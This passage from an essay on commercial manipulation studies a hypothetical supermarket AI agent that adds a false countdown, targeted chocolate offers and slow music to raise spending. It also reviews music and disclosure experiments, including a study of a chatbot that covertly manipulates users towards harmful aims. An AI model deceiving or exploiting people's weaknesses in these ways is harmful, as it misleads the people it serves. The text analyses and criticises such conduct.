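Suppose two branches of the supermarket move the pasta sauce next to the pasta. A manager moves it in one branch because customers keep asking where it is, and the agent moves it in the other because spending rose in a trial. Each branch sells 40 more jars a week, to the same sort of shopper, who sees the sauce and remembers needing it. If manipulation depends only on shoppers' thinking, then either both changes are manipulative or neither is. On Klenk's view, the manager's change is not manipulative, but the agent's seems to be.

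The manager and the agent both put the sauce by the pasta. If it sold better at the far end of the shop, where people looking for it would pick up biscuits on the way, the manager would leave it by the pasta but the agent would move it. The agent has already put the milk and the eggs at opposite ends of the shop. So the shopper in the agent's branch loses nothing because of where the sauce is, but she has less reason to trust the layout.

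On this view, an influence can be manipulative even when it is meant to produce a good outcome. Klenk calls it manipulation when a school cafeteria manager places healthy food where pupils will take more of it, because the manager chose the arrangement for its effect on what pupils eat and not because it would help them understand anything.

The agent may also have acted manipulatively even if the shopper was not manipulated. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, treats these as separate questions and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. People who bought because of the countdown have a complaint, because it deceived them. It is hard to find an injustice in the sale of the sauce unless the chain had a duty to consider its customers' reasons when it arranged the shelves. Klenk thinks that ignoring such a duty can be an injustice, but whether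 shops have one is open to argument.

### How much of ordinary shopkeeping it covers

Klenk accepts that his definition makes "very many economic interactions" manipulative, since sellers seldom aim to reveal buyers' reasons. He doesn't think this counts against the definition, because he doesn't use "manipulative" to mean "wrong". Parents manipulate small children all the time, often permissibly. In *Interpersonal Manipulation* he adds that manipulation is wrong where the norms of the situation call for persuasion, but he doesn't say what those norms are for shops. If the definition classes every line of the log as manipulative, a manager still has to work out which lines to undo.

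Whether every line does get that verdict depends on an ambiguity in the test. Klenk's way of applying it is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Would the makers of Headspace, a meditation app, have chosen its "Mindful Moments" notifications if these had not revealed to users any reasons for being mindful? If they would have, because notifications keep people using the app, the notifications are manipulative. (The 2021 paper has "no" at this point, where its own definition requires "yes".)

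The sauce passes the same test, because if putting it by the pasta hadn't helped anyone find it or remember it, sales would not have risen and the agent would have put it back. An honest discount also passes, because a discount that nobody knows about sells nothing. The false countdown fails because the agent kept it even though it gives shoppers no real reason to hurry. The distance between the milk and the eggs fails for the same reason. These verdicts are sensible, but the politician also passes, even though Klenk is clear that she is a manipulator, because her arguments would win no votes if they gave voters no reasons.

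To count her as manipulative, we have to ask whether she would have used these arguments if they had worked just as well without giving anyone a reason. She would have. But the agent would also have made every change in its log, including the sauce, if it had worked just as well without giving anyone a reason, and many shopkeepers would have cut their prices on the same condition. A café owner who buys comfortable chairs avoids that verdict only if she would have refused uncomfortable ones that sold more coffee. Some owners would refuse because they like a pleasant room, but a chain that has told its agent to maximize spending can't cite such a preference.

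The looser question is more useful to the manager, who can use it to distinguish the sauce from the countdown without calling a pleasant shop manipulative when people stay because they can tell it is pleasant. But the question is no longer only about how the agent chose. To know whether the sauce would have sold without helping anyone, the manager must again ask how the change influences shoppers.

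Klenk also suggests comparing the method actually chosen with the one that an influencer trying to reveal reasons would have chosen. The chain could run the search twice, first rewarding spending and then rewarding the share of shoppers who find what they came for and can say what it costs. Both searches would probably put the sauce by the pasta, but the second probably wouldn't put the milk and eggs so far apart. A difference between the two layouts is only a clue, though, because finding things is a rough stand-in for having reasons to buy them.

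### Whether a machine can be indifferent

Indifference sounds like an attitude, and a bandit algorithm has no attitudes. Pepp and colleagues notice this problem in Baron's definition of manipulation. Concern can be insufficient only where more was required, and none is required of a stone, for example, so the definition may imply that only moral agents can manipulate.

Yet people readily say that machines manipulate. Writers on AI risk worry that an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that can only answer questions, would manipulate someone into letting it out, though they don't know whether it would have intentions. Pepp and colleagues consider three explanations. People may be talking loosely, as when they say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary, though loose talk may still help them decide what to regulate and whom to hold responsible. The ordinary concept of manipulation may already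 cover machines, if it depends on the kind of influence and not the state of mind behind it. Or it may be worth adopting a concept that covers machines, whether or not the ordinary one does. They lean towards the last, partly because lawmakers would not have to judge what is in people's minds.

A definition of manipulation based purely on effects would be too broad. Pepp and colleagues imagine Jane, who is superstitious about stepping on cracks and is frightened when she mistakes a thin streak of mud on the pavement for one. The mud has caused a false belief and a needless fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. So they add the condition that a feature's influence is manipulation only if the feature is there partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud doesn't meet this condition, since its tendency to frighten Jane isn't why it looks like a crack. Facebook's advertising system, however,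 shows someone a particular advertisement partly because that person is likely to click on it.

The condition works well in the supermarket case. Suppose an ageing lamp over the meat counter turns slightly red, and shoppers think the meat is fresher than it is. At first this is an accident. If the manager notices that meat sales are up and cancels the repair, the tint is there because of its effect on shoppers. The agent's warm tint was there for the same reason from the day it proved effective, although nobody had thought about it.

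Klenk answers the worry about attitudes in the same way. A subscription that is hard to cancel functions to lock customers in, whatever its designers had in mind, and that function explains the design. Indifference then requires no inner state, only that revealing reasons does not help explain why this method was chosen.

This reply seems to work for a bandit algorithm. Its objective and record of trials explain what it does, and anyone who reads them can see that informing shoppers mattered only as a way to increase sales. The reply is harder to apply to language-model agents. Luna's plan for a shop without price tags would clearly be an attempt to influence shoppers only if it came from a guess about profit, and Luna's own account of its reasons wouldn't be enough to establish whether it did.

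A language-model agent, however, has a better chance of passing the test. In 2021 Klenk suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most machines could not grasp causes, let alone reasons. That suspicion is hard to maintain now that an operator can tell an agent to help shoppers compare products, and the agent can explain how a clearer label would help them. By 2024 Klenk listed the risk of classing generative AI as manipulative too broadly among the problems his view still had to solve.

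Even when the reply succeeds, it shows only that a machine's influence can be manipulative, not that the machine is to blame. Baron's "insufficient concern" describes the chain much better than the agent. The chain could have asked the agent for something besides spending, and it had six months to read the log.

The operator's choices also affect the verdict on the agent. Suppose the agent may choose only from a list of changes that staff approved because each one helps shoppers find or compare things. The agent still ranks the changes by sales, but those that reach the shelves are now there partly because they inform people. If the agent finds a misleading combination of approved changes, the chain can fairly say that it wasn't indifferent to whether shoppers were informed, though perhaps it should have checked more carefully. The chain loses that defence if it sees the combination in the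 log and keeps it because spending rose.

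## Views that deny a single test

Every test so far either allows some changes that seem wrong or rules out some that seem harmless. Several writers conclude that the manager should stop looking for a single feature that makes an influence manipulative. Some would look instead at how people fare, some at several features together or at the particular right a change infringes, and others at the power a shop has over its customers.

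### Steering people well

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges by pointing out that anyone who arranges a setting steers the people in it. A supermarket has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to describe an operation somehow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some evidence suggests patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 percent survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. The surgeon can give both figures, but one has to come first. If every arrangement steers people, steering alone can't make an arrangement wrong. Thaler and Sunstein would ask instead whether it leaves people better off by their own standards. One way to find out is to ask people for their considered judgment, meaning what they say about a choice after reflection, with the relevant facts and without pressure.

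The standard reply is that unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence, any more than the crowded train excuses Jones's shove. Douglas attacks a related defence in *The Mere Substitution Defence of nudging works for neurointerventions too*, which is that a nudge only replaces one influence with another of the same kind. He argues that if this defence justifies ordinary nudges, it also justifies a neurochemical intervention that most people would think wrong. A shopper's brain chemistry already affects what she buys, so someone who slipped her a mild drug could say that he had only replaced one chemical influence with another.

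The train example doesn't show that deliberate influence is always wrong, so part of the defence still holds. A passenger who leans on his neighbour to stop a child from falling also pushes on purpose, and no one minds. So a critic of the supermarket's shelves has to explain what makes this arrangement worse than another the shop could have chosen.

The defence also covers only part of the agent's log. It applies to the shelves and the magazine box, but the app didn't need a countdown or a late-evening chocolate offer, so the chain can't say that it was bound to influence people one way or the other in those cases.

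Judging by results would permit a cafeteria to put fruit at eye level if diners are glad of it on reflection, though Noggle and Klenk both count this as manipulation. It would count against a rack of sweets by the till if most buyers regretted their purchases, even if a large sign explained why the rack was there. Susser and colleagues would not object to a rack with such a sign.

The risk is that someone else decides what shoppers ought to regret. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many common sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, objects that they infer manipulation from purchases they themselves find foolish, and that this shows contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they are. The chain can avoid this mistake by asking its customers which purchases they regret.

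### Why a shop can't plead good aims

Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, argue that businesses can seldom say they meant to help, as a public health office can when it puts fruit at eye level. They agree with defenders of nudges that unreasoned influence is everywhere. Yawning is contagious, for example, but someone who yawns involuntarily isn't manipulating the people who yawn in response. They also doubt that manipulation usually makes people's decisions less rational than they would otherwise be. Most people choose cereal without much thought, regardless of who stocked the shelf or why.

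They therefore look at the influencer's intentions. A commercial website, like a billboard, is a tool that a company builds to make money, and the purpose that matters is the company's. This approach doesn't require deciding whether the supermarket's agent has intentions, because the chain deployed it to increase spending.

The natural defence of the chain is Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. A seller who cares only about money can still serve customers well when those customers know what they want and can go elsewhere. Nys and Engelen answer that shoppers often have no fixed preferences, so clever design can lead them to buy more or to buy things that are worse for them.

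How bad this kind of influence is depends on what the shopper cares about. A marketer who buys eye-level shelf space may determine which meatless sausage a vegetarian takes home, but won't get her to buy pork. The marketer exploits the choices her commitments leave open without getting her to violate them. An online casino that tempts people who are trying to stop gambling does get them to act against their commitments. A fitness app may help someone act on hers by getting her out for a run she had been putting off. Nys and Engelen object to all three businesses because each cares about its customers' aims only as far as doing so is profitable.

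The objection is weakest against the fitness app. If the user gets her run and the company gets its fee, it is hard to see what the company should change. Noggle would find no mistake in her thinking, and Susser and colleagues would find nothing hidden if the app explained its reminders. Nys and Engelen concede that they would need a further argument, perhaps from Kant's ethics, to show why the company's motive matters when the user's autonomy is intact. Their argument does show that the chain would have to defend the agent's changes by showing that shoppers are glad of them, rather than by citing concern for shoppers.

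### Manipulation as a matter of degree

In another of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants to be in a psychiatric ward makes a police officer believe he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him anyway. The man seems to have manipulated both, although only the officer believed anything false. One definition may never cover everything people call manipulation, because the cases are as different as those of the psychiatrist, Othello and a nagged parent.

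Cohen draws this conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains his view, people see an influence as manipulation when it resembles operating a person like a machine. The resemblance is stronger if the influencer:

- intends to influence people in this machine-like way
- gets into their heads
- exploits their psychological weaknesses
- conceals what is going on
- has effects on them that they don't want
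- does something that people wouldn't expect in that situation.

No set of these features is both necessary and sufficient for manipulation. Most come in degrees, so no sharp line separates manipulation from other influence.

This explains the unease about the chocolate offer better than most single tests do. The offer works on a weakness, the customers can't see why they received it, some of them won't want the result, and few people expect a grocer to track when their resolutions tend to fail. None of these points is decisive, but together they make the offer look quite manipulative. The slow music has fewer of these features, and to a lesser degree, because people expect music in shops and most wouldn't mind staying a little longer.

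A mildly manipulative change may also be acceptable. Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad and works as a "lubricant" in social life. For example, a host may flatter a nervous guest a little to put them at ease. Cohen thinks manipulation has a bad name because people think of the extreme cases. So he could agree with Susser and colleagues that the music is somewhat manipulative and still see no reason to turn it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people who call something manipulation are usually criticizing it, and that a neutral definition loses this part of the meaning.

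An operator would find this view hard to turn into a rule. The chain would have to decide how much weight to give each feature and what total is too high, and Cohen's theory implies that no exact answer exists. The feature about expectations could also give odd results. If every shopping app used false countdowns, people would come to expect them, and the supermarket's countdown would become less manipulative by this measure, even though anyone who believed it would still lose money.

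### Asking what exactly is wrong

Barnhill suggests a way to make progress without settling what manipulation is. In a 2022 essay that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, she advises people to identify the specific feature of an influence that "sparks the charge of manipulation" and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. The manager could go through the log this way. The warm tint misleads people about the meat, so the shop should change the bulbs. Putting the milk and eggs far apart wastes people's time, so the shop should move them closer or admit that it thinks the extra sales are worth the annoyance. The chocolate offer uses a record of people's weak moments, so the shop should stop using purchase histories this way.

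Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation, but only when it infringes some other right. The countdown plausibly infringes a right not to be deceived about the terms of a sale, and the ticked box may take money from people who never agreed to pay it. It is hard to name a right that slow music infringes. On Gibert's view, playing it might therefore not be wrong even if it worked only on people who hadn't noticed it, the case that most worries Susser and colleagues.

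On Gibert's view, every clearly wrongful case must infringe an independent right, and in some cases that right is hard to identify. Daphne led Gabby from option A to option D by giving her good reasons at each step. If that was wrong, it isn't obvious which right Daphne infringed, unless Gabby had a right to know about the plan. Gibert would need some reason to believe in that right besides the fact that it would explain why Daphne acted wrongly.

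Sunstein, who elsewhere explains manipulation as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect, wants a legal right against it. He thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law if it identifies the practices regulators should stop. Two of his examples show why he might be right. In one, a hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and then adds $90 in compulsory fees. In the other, a father presses his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising them and how little time he may have left. A rule that hotels must advertise the full price, here $290, would address the first case without anyone having to decide whether the father is manipulating his child.

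Such a rule would also cover a hotel owner who honestly assumed that everyone knew about the fees, though Belohrad and Whitfield would find no hidden intention there. But it would not cover the father, however guilty he made his child feel. A shop that treated the law as its only standard could likewise keep using every trick that the drafters had overlooked.

### Power and the relationship between shop and visitor

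Suppose the chain moves its own brand of cereal to eye level, and shoppers now buy a box of it instead of a rival's on one visit in fifty. That is 400 boxes a week in the example supermarket and 200,000 across 500 similar branches, which might be enough to put a small cereal maker out of business. No shopper has much to complain about, since she paid about the same for a similar cereal. But a few people at the chain now have a large say in which cereal makers survive, and outsiders can't easily check how they use it because only the chain sees the results of its experiments. Similarly, a news feed can decide a close election by swaying one voter in a hundred, even though it has little effect on most of its readers.

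Structural views judge the whole arrangement between firms and the public rather than one influence on one person. They give individual consent little weight. A shopper who refuses to share her data hardly reduces a retail chain's power, because the chain can learn what works on other shoppers and then use it on her. Some remedies may add to the problem. If a government told a platform to steer people towards reliable news, the platform would have more control over what they read.

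Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, look at the relationship between a firm and each of its customers. They argue that almost everyone, not only certain groups such as children, has some weakness that a seller could use in the right conditions. A firm that records what people do and can change the screen at any moment is well placed to find those conditions, and it learns more the longer someone uses the service. They also distinguish a potential vulnerability from one that has taken effect. The supermarket's customers became potentially vulnerable when the chain began to store their purchase histories, months before anyone received a chocolate offer.

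Helberger and colleagues give the example of *Pokémon Go*, a phone game in which players collect creatures by walking around outside. Some creatures hatch from eggs, but only after the player puts the egg in an "incubator" and walks a set distance. The game's maker, Niantic, sells extra incubators. It can change which creatures the eggs contain, see how this affects incubator sales, and then announce a short event with the most popular creatures and a bulk discount on incubators. Each offer may be honest, but Helberger and colleagues worry that Niantic keeps learning what makes players spend, while the players have no control over what appears.

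Unlike Nys and Engelen, they think intent should not matter. They would even keep the word "manipulation" out of the law, because they think it implies intent, and a harmful design does the same damage whatever its maker intended.

*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger 2026), a brief on planned European legislation, argues that rules about single decisions miss much of the problem. Autoplay and endless scrolling wear people down and gradually change what they do and want, without necessarily tricking anyone into a particular choice. Albert and colleagues trace this to a conflict between the company's interest in users' time, attention and money and the users' interest in running their own lives. Because outsiders may not be able to see how a design works, they would require companies to prove that it doesn't exploit people.

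Brenncke notes in *Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* that sellers were exploiting the way people behave before the internet existed, and that the issue also arises in physical shops, though data have made the practice more common and more effective.

Structural views are stricter than the earlier ones about a shop that keeps a detailed profile of what tempts each customer. Under structural views, this is a problem even in a month when the shop makes no offers, whereas the earlier views apply only once the shop tries to influence someone. But structural views provide less basis for criticizing a market trader who deceives a customer by shouting "last one!" with a full crate under the table, because he knows nothing about her and may never see her again.

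The main weakness of these views is that they don't separate the manipulative changes in the log from the acceptable ones. The helpful pasta sauce and the false countdown came from the same agent, working with the same data for the same chain. A conflict of interest isn't enough to condemn a change either, since every seller would like to charge more than customers would like to pay. Helberger and colleagues accept that a customer's vulnerability doesn't by itself mean she has been wronged. The wrong begins when a seller targets that vulnerability to distort her choices, and the manager needs something like the earlier tests to tell when a choice is distorted. Structural views are more useful for deciding which shops need watching and who should have to produce the evidence.

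### Three disputes about facts

Much of the disagreement over what the manager should do depends on facts that experiments or records could establish.

One dispute is whether these influences work only when people don't notice them. A store could test this by posting a sign about its slow music. If shoppers who read the sign bought just as much as those who didn't, disclosure would not protect them, and critics of the music would need an objection that doesn't depend on shoppers being unaware of its influence.

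Another question is whether the influences lead people to choices they would reject on reflection. If 25 of the 27 extra magazine buyers wanted their $2 back once someone pointed out the charge, the box would fail Thaler and Sunstein's own standard. If only two did, the box would look more like a useful suggestion. The answer matters less to Klenk, who would ask why the chain chose the box, and to structural critics, who would ask what else the chain could do with the same power.

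The remaining dispute is whether manipulative designs can arise when nobody intends them. People may sometimes manipulate others without consciously meaning to. The philosopher Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who makes relatives who neglect her feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts. Optimizing software raises the same question on a larger scale. If software designed only to increase sales or viewing time regularly finds and exploits people's weaknesses, a definition of manipulation that requires intent will miss many of the cases that matter most. If it rarely does so, scrutiny should focus on the people who write the objectives and approve the designs.

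## What shop experiments show about unnoticed influence

Researchers have tested background music in shops since the early 1980s. Since about 2015 they have also tested what happens when people learn they are being nudged, mostly by defaults such as pre-ticked boxes. Hardly anyone seems to have combined the two, so nobody knows how a sign about the supermarket's slow music would affect shoppers. The experiments still give a fair idea of how strong such influences are and how much they depend on people not knowing about them.

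### Slow music and spending

The agent's slow music has a well-known precedent in an experiment that the marketing researcher Ronald Milliman published in 1982. Over nine weeks, one American supermarket played slow music, fast music or none. *Effects of Music on Consumer Behavior* explains that he measured how quickly shoppers moved, how much the shop sold each day and whether customers knew that music was playing. Shoppers moved more slowly and the shop sold more with music at 72 beats per minute than at 92 or more, according to Retail Design Lab's *Speed of movement of the consumer*. The marketing software company HubSpot says the difference in spending was 38 percent.

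That is more than six times what the supermarket's agent gained from all its changes together, but it comes from a single shop over nine weeks. If Milliman divided the time equally, each kind of music was played for 21 days, and a holiday weekend or a spell of bad weather can noticeably shift an average over so few days.

Later trials have mostly found less. *Effects of music in service environments* (Herrington, 1996) reported that tempo and volume had no observable effect in another supermarket, although whether shoppers liked the music affected how long they stayed and how much they spent. *It is all in the mix* (Knoferle, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested four playlists in three Swiss department stores. Tempo made no difference to sales when the songs were in major keys, which tend to sound happy, but in minor keys, which tend to sound sad, the stores sold more with slow songs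 than with fast ones. The team had hourly takings from 60 checkouts, but all three stores played the same playlist at the same time, and each playlist ran on only three days. The team adjusted for the weather and the day of the week, but that can only partly make up for having so few days.

The largest trial, reported in *Background Music in Retail* (Krywuczky, Verlegh and Kocaman, 2025), found no detectable difference in total sales between stores playing slow music and stores playing fast music. It used all 140 Dutch stores of a beauty chain, randomly assigning 70 to each tempo for six weeks and balancing the groups by store type and the previous year's sales. Given the margin of error, slow music could have raised sales by several percent or lowered them, but the results rule out an effect anywhere near 38 percent.

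Slow music did raise the figure for sales to members of the chain's loyalty scheme by 3 to 4 percent, but two problems weaken this evidence. Krywuczky and colleagues analysed four outcomes, and this one would fall just short of statistical significance after a standard correction for four tests. The member figure is also higher in the chain's smaller stores than in busy ones that sell more than twice as much, so it may measure members' share of sales rather than the amount they spent.

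Slow music may well slow people down without making them spend more. In the restaurant experiment in *How Does Background Music Affect Dining Duration, Tips and Bill Amounts*, diners stayed longer when the music was slow, but their bills didn't change.

It is also unclear why slow music works when it does. Knoferle and colleagues cite research in which a period of slow music seemed shorter than one of fast music. If shoppers linger because they misjudge the time, they have the sort of false belief that would make the music manipulative on Noggle's theory. Krywuczky and colleagues suggest instead that regular customers may arrive in a mood to explore and that slow music suits this mood, which would involve no mistake. Both teams measured only sales, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

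### French music and German wine

North, Hargreaves and McKendrick (1999), in *The influence of in-store music on wine selections*, tested whether music could change which product people chose. For two weeks, an English supermarket display of French and German wines played French music one day and German music the next. Browne (1997), in *Chardonnay Chauvinism*, describes the precautions. There were four wines from each country, of similar price and dryness, and the team swapped their positions halfway through. Los Angeles Times' *Background Music Influences Buying Decisions, Study Finds* gives the number of bottles sold:

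| Music | French bottles | German bottles | French share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| German | 12 | 22 | 35% |

Afterwards 44 customers, about half the buyers, filled in a questionnaire. Only 6 said that the type of music had influenced their choice.

The bottle counts suggest that only some of the other 38 customers were mistaken, though people often cite that figure as if all of them were. The French share was 48 percentage points higher with French music. If the same sort of people shopped on both kinds of day, about 48 in 100 buyers would have chosen the other country's wine had the other music been playing, which is about 21 of the 44 customers. Even if all 6 who credited the music were right, about 15 others were wrong about their own choice. That leaves about 23 who correctly said the music had made no difference to them.

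These numbers are rough because, as *Wine psychology* points out, the experiment rests on only 82 bottles. *In-store selection of wine* (2003) describes a repeat with 435 visitors to a wine store, which found no significant effect. Customers of a specialist store may be less influenced by music because they already know what they want, or the first result may have been partly luck. *Multisensory Flavour Perception* offers some support for the effect, describing a North American canteen where Spanish music led more diners to choose paella over Italian food. Music strongly associated with a country therefore probably does sway some choices, though the first experiment likely exaggerated how many.

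### Three kinds of unawareness

The Los Angeles Times thought the wine experiment gave new legitimacy to subliminal advertising, which uses images or sounds too brief or faint to perceive consciously. But an accordion playing beside the wine shelf is easy to hear. Most buyers were unaware of something else, and arguments about covert influence often confuse three kinds of ignorance:

- A shopper may not notice the stimulus. She never hears the music or sees the ticked box.
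- She may not know its effect. She hears the music but doesn't realize that it is changing what she buys.
- She may not know its purpose. She doesn't realize that the shop chose the music in order to sell more.

Most people notice shop music. *How Store Music Increases Grocery Sales*, a Progressive Grocer article that also promotes a supplier of such music, cites research in which 72.6 percent of shoppers noticed the music in grocery stores. The question on the wine questionnaire was whether the music had affected customers, so one who answered no may still have heard the accordion, and may even have guessed that the shop wanted to sell French wine.

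Someone can know that supermarkets choose music to increase sales and still be sure that it doesn't work on her. A store could use a short sign to explain the music's purpose and add that slow music makes people buy more. But the sign can't show her whether she is one of those people, and she has no easy way to find out.

This matters for the covert-influence view because its supporters don't all have the same kind of ignorance in mind. Susser and colleagues argue that frightening pictures on cigarette packets aren't hidden influence because smokers can guess their purpose. For Strudler, manipulation works only because the person is unaware of the chain of events that produces its effect. If a shopper knows why the music is slow but not what it does to her, the influence isn't hidden by Susser and colleagues' reasoning, but it may still be manipulation by Strudler's test.

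### How large the effects are

*Calibrating 30 Years of Experimental Research* (Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, 2016) pooled 66 studies of music, scent and colour, with 135 measured effects and 15,621 participants. It expressed each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no relation and 1 or −1 when the relation is perfect. Psychologists conventionally call an r of 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

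The presence of music had an average correlation of 0.13 with what Roschk and colleagues call behavioural intentions, which combine stated plans to buy or return with actual spending. For scent, the correlation was 0.05. Warm colours such as red and orange left people more stimulated but less satisfied than cool colours did, with no reliable effect on intentions.

A correlation of 0.13 means that if we compared a random shopper from a shop with music and one from a similar shop without it, the shopper who heard music would be the keener buyer in about 57 of 100 such pairs, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If music had no effect, the figure would be 50. For scent it is about 53. These differences are too small for anyone watching a single customer to tell whether the music or scent had mattered.

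A shop can still profit from effects that small. Suppose the supermarket's customers spend an average of $40 a visit, with a standard deviation of $30. The agent's 6 percent gain then adds $2.40 a visit. That corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.04, well below what psychologists call small. With 20,000 visits a week, it brings in an extra $48,000 a week.

The pooled figures are probably too high. The studies contain 74 separate samples, averaging 211 people each. By the usual standards, an experiment of that size with two equal groups can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.19 or more. If music's true effect is 0.13, many experiments will miss it, and chance will often have inflated the effect in those that detect it. Journals prefer to publish positive findings, and 64 of the 66 studies came from journals.

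Roschk and colleagues checked for publication bias by calculating how many unpublished studies with null results would make each finding non-significant. For music's effect on intentions, the number was 314, far more than are likely to exist. This makes it hard to believe that music has no effect, but it doesn't correct the estimate of the size of the effect.

For eight of the twelve relationships that Roschk and colleagues examined, results also varied from study to study by more than chance would explain. Correlations between music and intentions ranged from −0.06 to 0.40. The average was 0.20 in service businesses, 0.11 in shops, and close to zero online.

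In *Beauty in the eyes of the beholder*, Oduro and De Nisco (2023) pooled 76 articles on the visible parts of shop design. The average correlations with shopping outcomes were 0.28 for product display, 0.24 for colour, 0.23 for layout and 0.22 for lighting. The comparison with music is rough because the outcomes differ. Still, a product display is about the most noticeable thing in a shop, and it has one of the largest effects. So a stimulus can influence shoppers even when they notice it, though they may not know how it affects them.

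Oduro and De Nisco also found a stronger average effect on people's intentions (0.32) than on approach behaviour (0.22), which in this field usually means actions such as staying and looking around. Studies that ask people what they would buy may therefore overstate the effect on what they actually buy.

### Telling people about the nudge

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the clearest tests of disclosure. The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, about 50 years old on average. Each filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that states which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. For five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube, the form had an answer already selected. A random half of the participants saw answers that favoured prolonging life, and the other half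 saw answers that favoured comfort.

Some participants read about the defaults before they started and others only after they finished. The explanation included the fact that other people had received the opposite default. Everyone then answered the same questions again on a form with nothing selected. Averaged over the five treatments, these are the shares who chose comfort:

| What they knew | Comfort default | Prolong-life default | Gap |
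|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told afterwards, then chose again | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The gap was more than two fifths smaller with a warning, but most of it remained. The reduction may have little to do with people resisting a nudge. People who don't know where a default came from can reasonably take it as advice, but once they learn that it was random, they no longer have that reason to follow it.

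The gap in the table's last row is more surprising because by then people knew about the default and had no box to untick, so neither ignorance nor laziness can explain why the default still affected them. It may have changed how they thought about the treatments, or they may have wanted to be consistent.

The defaults had no effect on answers to a more general question about the goal of care, where over three quarters of participants chose comfort whatever the default was. The defaults changed choices only on details about which participants had less settled views. Nys and Engelen's vegetarian shopper is a similar case.

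Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which a default raised people's contributions to climate protection. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these messages significantly weakened the default's effect, although in a working-paper version they call the evidence on the first message "somewhat inconclusive".

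Most later experiments had similar results. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed tests of disclosure in choices about charity donations, food, personal data and other matters, and found that telling people about a nudge generally didn't reduce its effect. Two of the field studies were similar to the cafeteria example. They gave healthier food a more prominent place and told customers about it, and the disclosure made no difference. In a few experiments, disclosure increased compliance.

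Michaelsen is cautious about this result for several reasons. Experimenters disclosed different things about their nudges, which makes their findings hard to combine, and a disclosure may sway people through its tone or timing as well as its content. Many participants also seem not to have taken in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer could pick out what it had said from a short list of answers. In two experiments, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option without a disclosure, and almost 60 percent noticed it with one.

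A small change in awareness like that makes a null result hard to interpret. Suppose a default works only on people who don't notice it, as the strictest version of the covert-influence view predicts, and that it moves choices by 10 percentage points without disclosure. If disclosure cuts the share who don't notice from 67 to 40 percent, the default should still move choices by 6 points. To detect this 4-point difference reliably, an experimenter could need nearly 5,000 people in each of four groups (with and without the default, with and without disclosure). Few experiments are nearly that large, so many would have reported no significant difference even if the default depended entirely on people not noticing it.

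### Telling people that an AI is steering them

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of disclosure. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The other half used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

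Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the ordinary chat window, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the position the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with DISARM. The smaller shift didn't require them to confront the chatbot, and fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged its motives.

It is harder to tell what about DISARM made the difference. It showed people how particular phrases might be influencing them, which is knowledge of effect, and also told them about the hidden aim. But a notice that a chatbot may be manipulating you is also an accusation, and participants who saw it trusted the chatbot's intentions much less (3.5 versus 5.0 on a seven-point scale). Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so Smith and colleagues can't say whether the same labels would have turned people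 against honest advice.

DISARM also displayed information that no shopper will have, the chatbot's own record of the tactic it planned to use in each reply. When the team used a language model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its answers matched those of human judges little better than chance, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other.

### Whether hidden influence has to stay hidden

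The experiments weaken the case for using Strudler's test to condemn most nudges. If a default keeps much of its power after people learn about it, it didn't work only because they were unaware. The same may be true of slow music.

Susser and colleagues' definition is harder to refute with data because it depends on whether an influence is hidden, and a default that nobody has disclosed is hidden even if it would still work when disclosed. The experiments do weaken the case for disclosure as a remedy, since the chain might put up its sign and sell as much overpriced cheese as before.

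DISARM shows that disclosure can sometimes remove most of an influence. The most likely reason for the difference is what people learn about the influence's purpose. Almost nobody would share the chatbot's aim, but many people share the aim of a default that gives money to charity or protects the climate, so they have little reason to resist the default when they find out about it.

Some of the exceptions in Michaelsen's review fit this explanation. In an experiment with an imaginary apartment purchase, disclosure made people less likely to choose luxury extras that were the default, but not environmentally friendly ones. In another, it weakened a nudge towards a high-risk lottery. The explanation doesn't fit a charity experiment in which the share of people giving away part of a 50-cent bonus fell from 62 to 50 percent.

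If the explanation is right, the mostly well-meant nudges in these experiments are a poor guide to commercial ones. Shoppers may act no differently when a sign says the fruit is at the front for their health, but may be annoyed enough to leave if a sign says the music is slow so that they will spend more. If a chain expects such a sign to reduce sales, it has some evidence that its customers would object to the influence.

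### Settings tuned to each visitor

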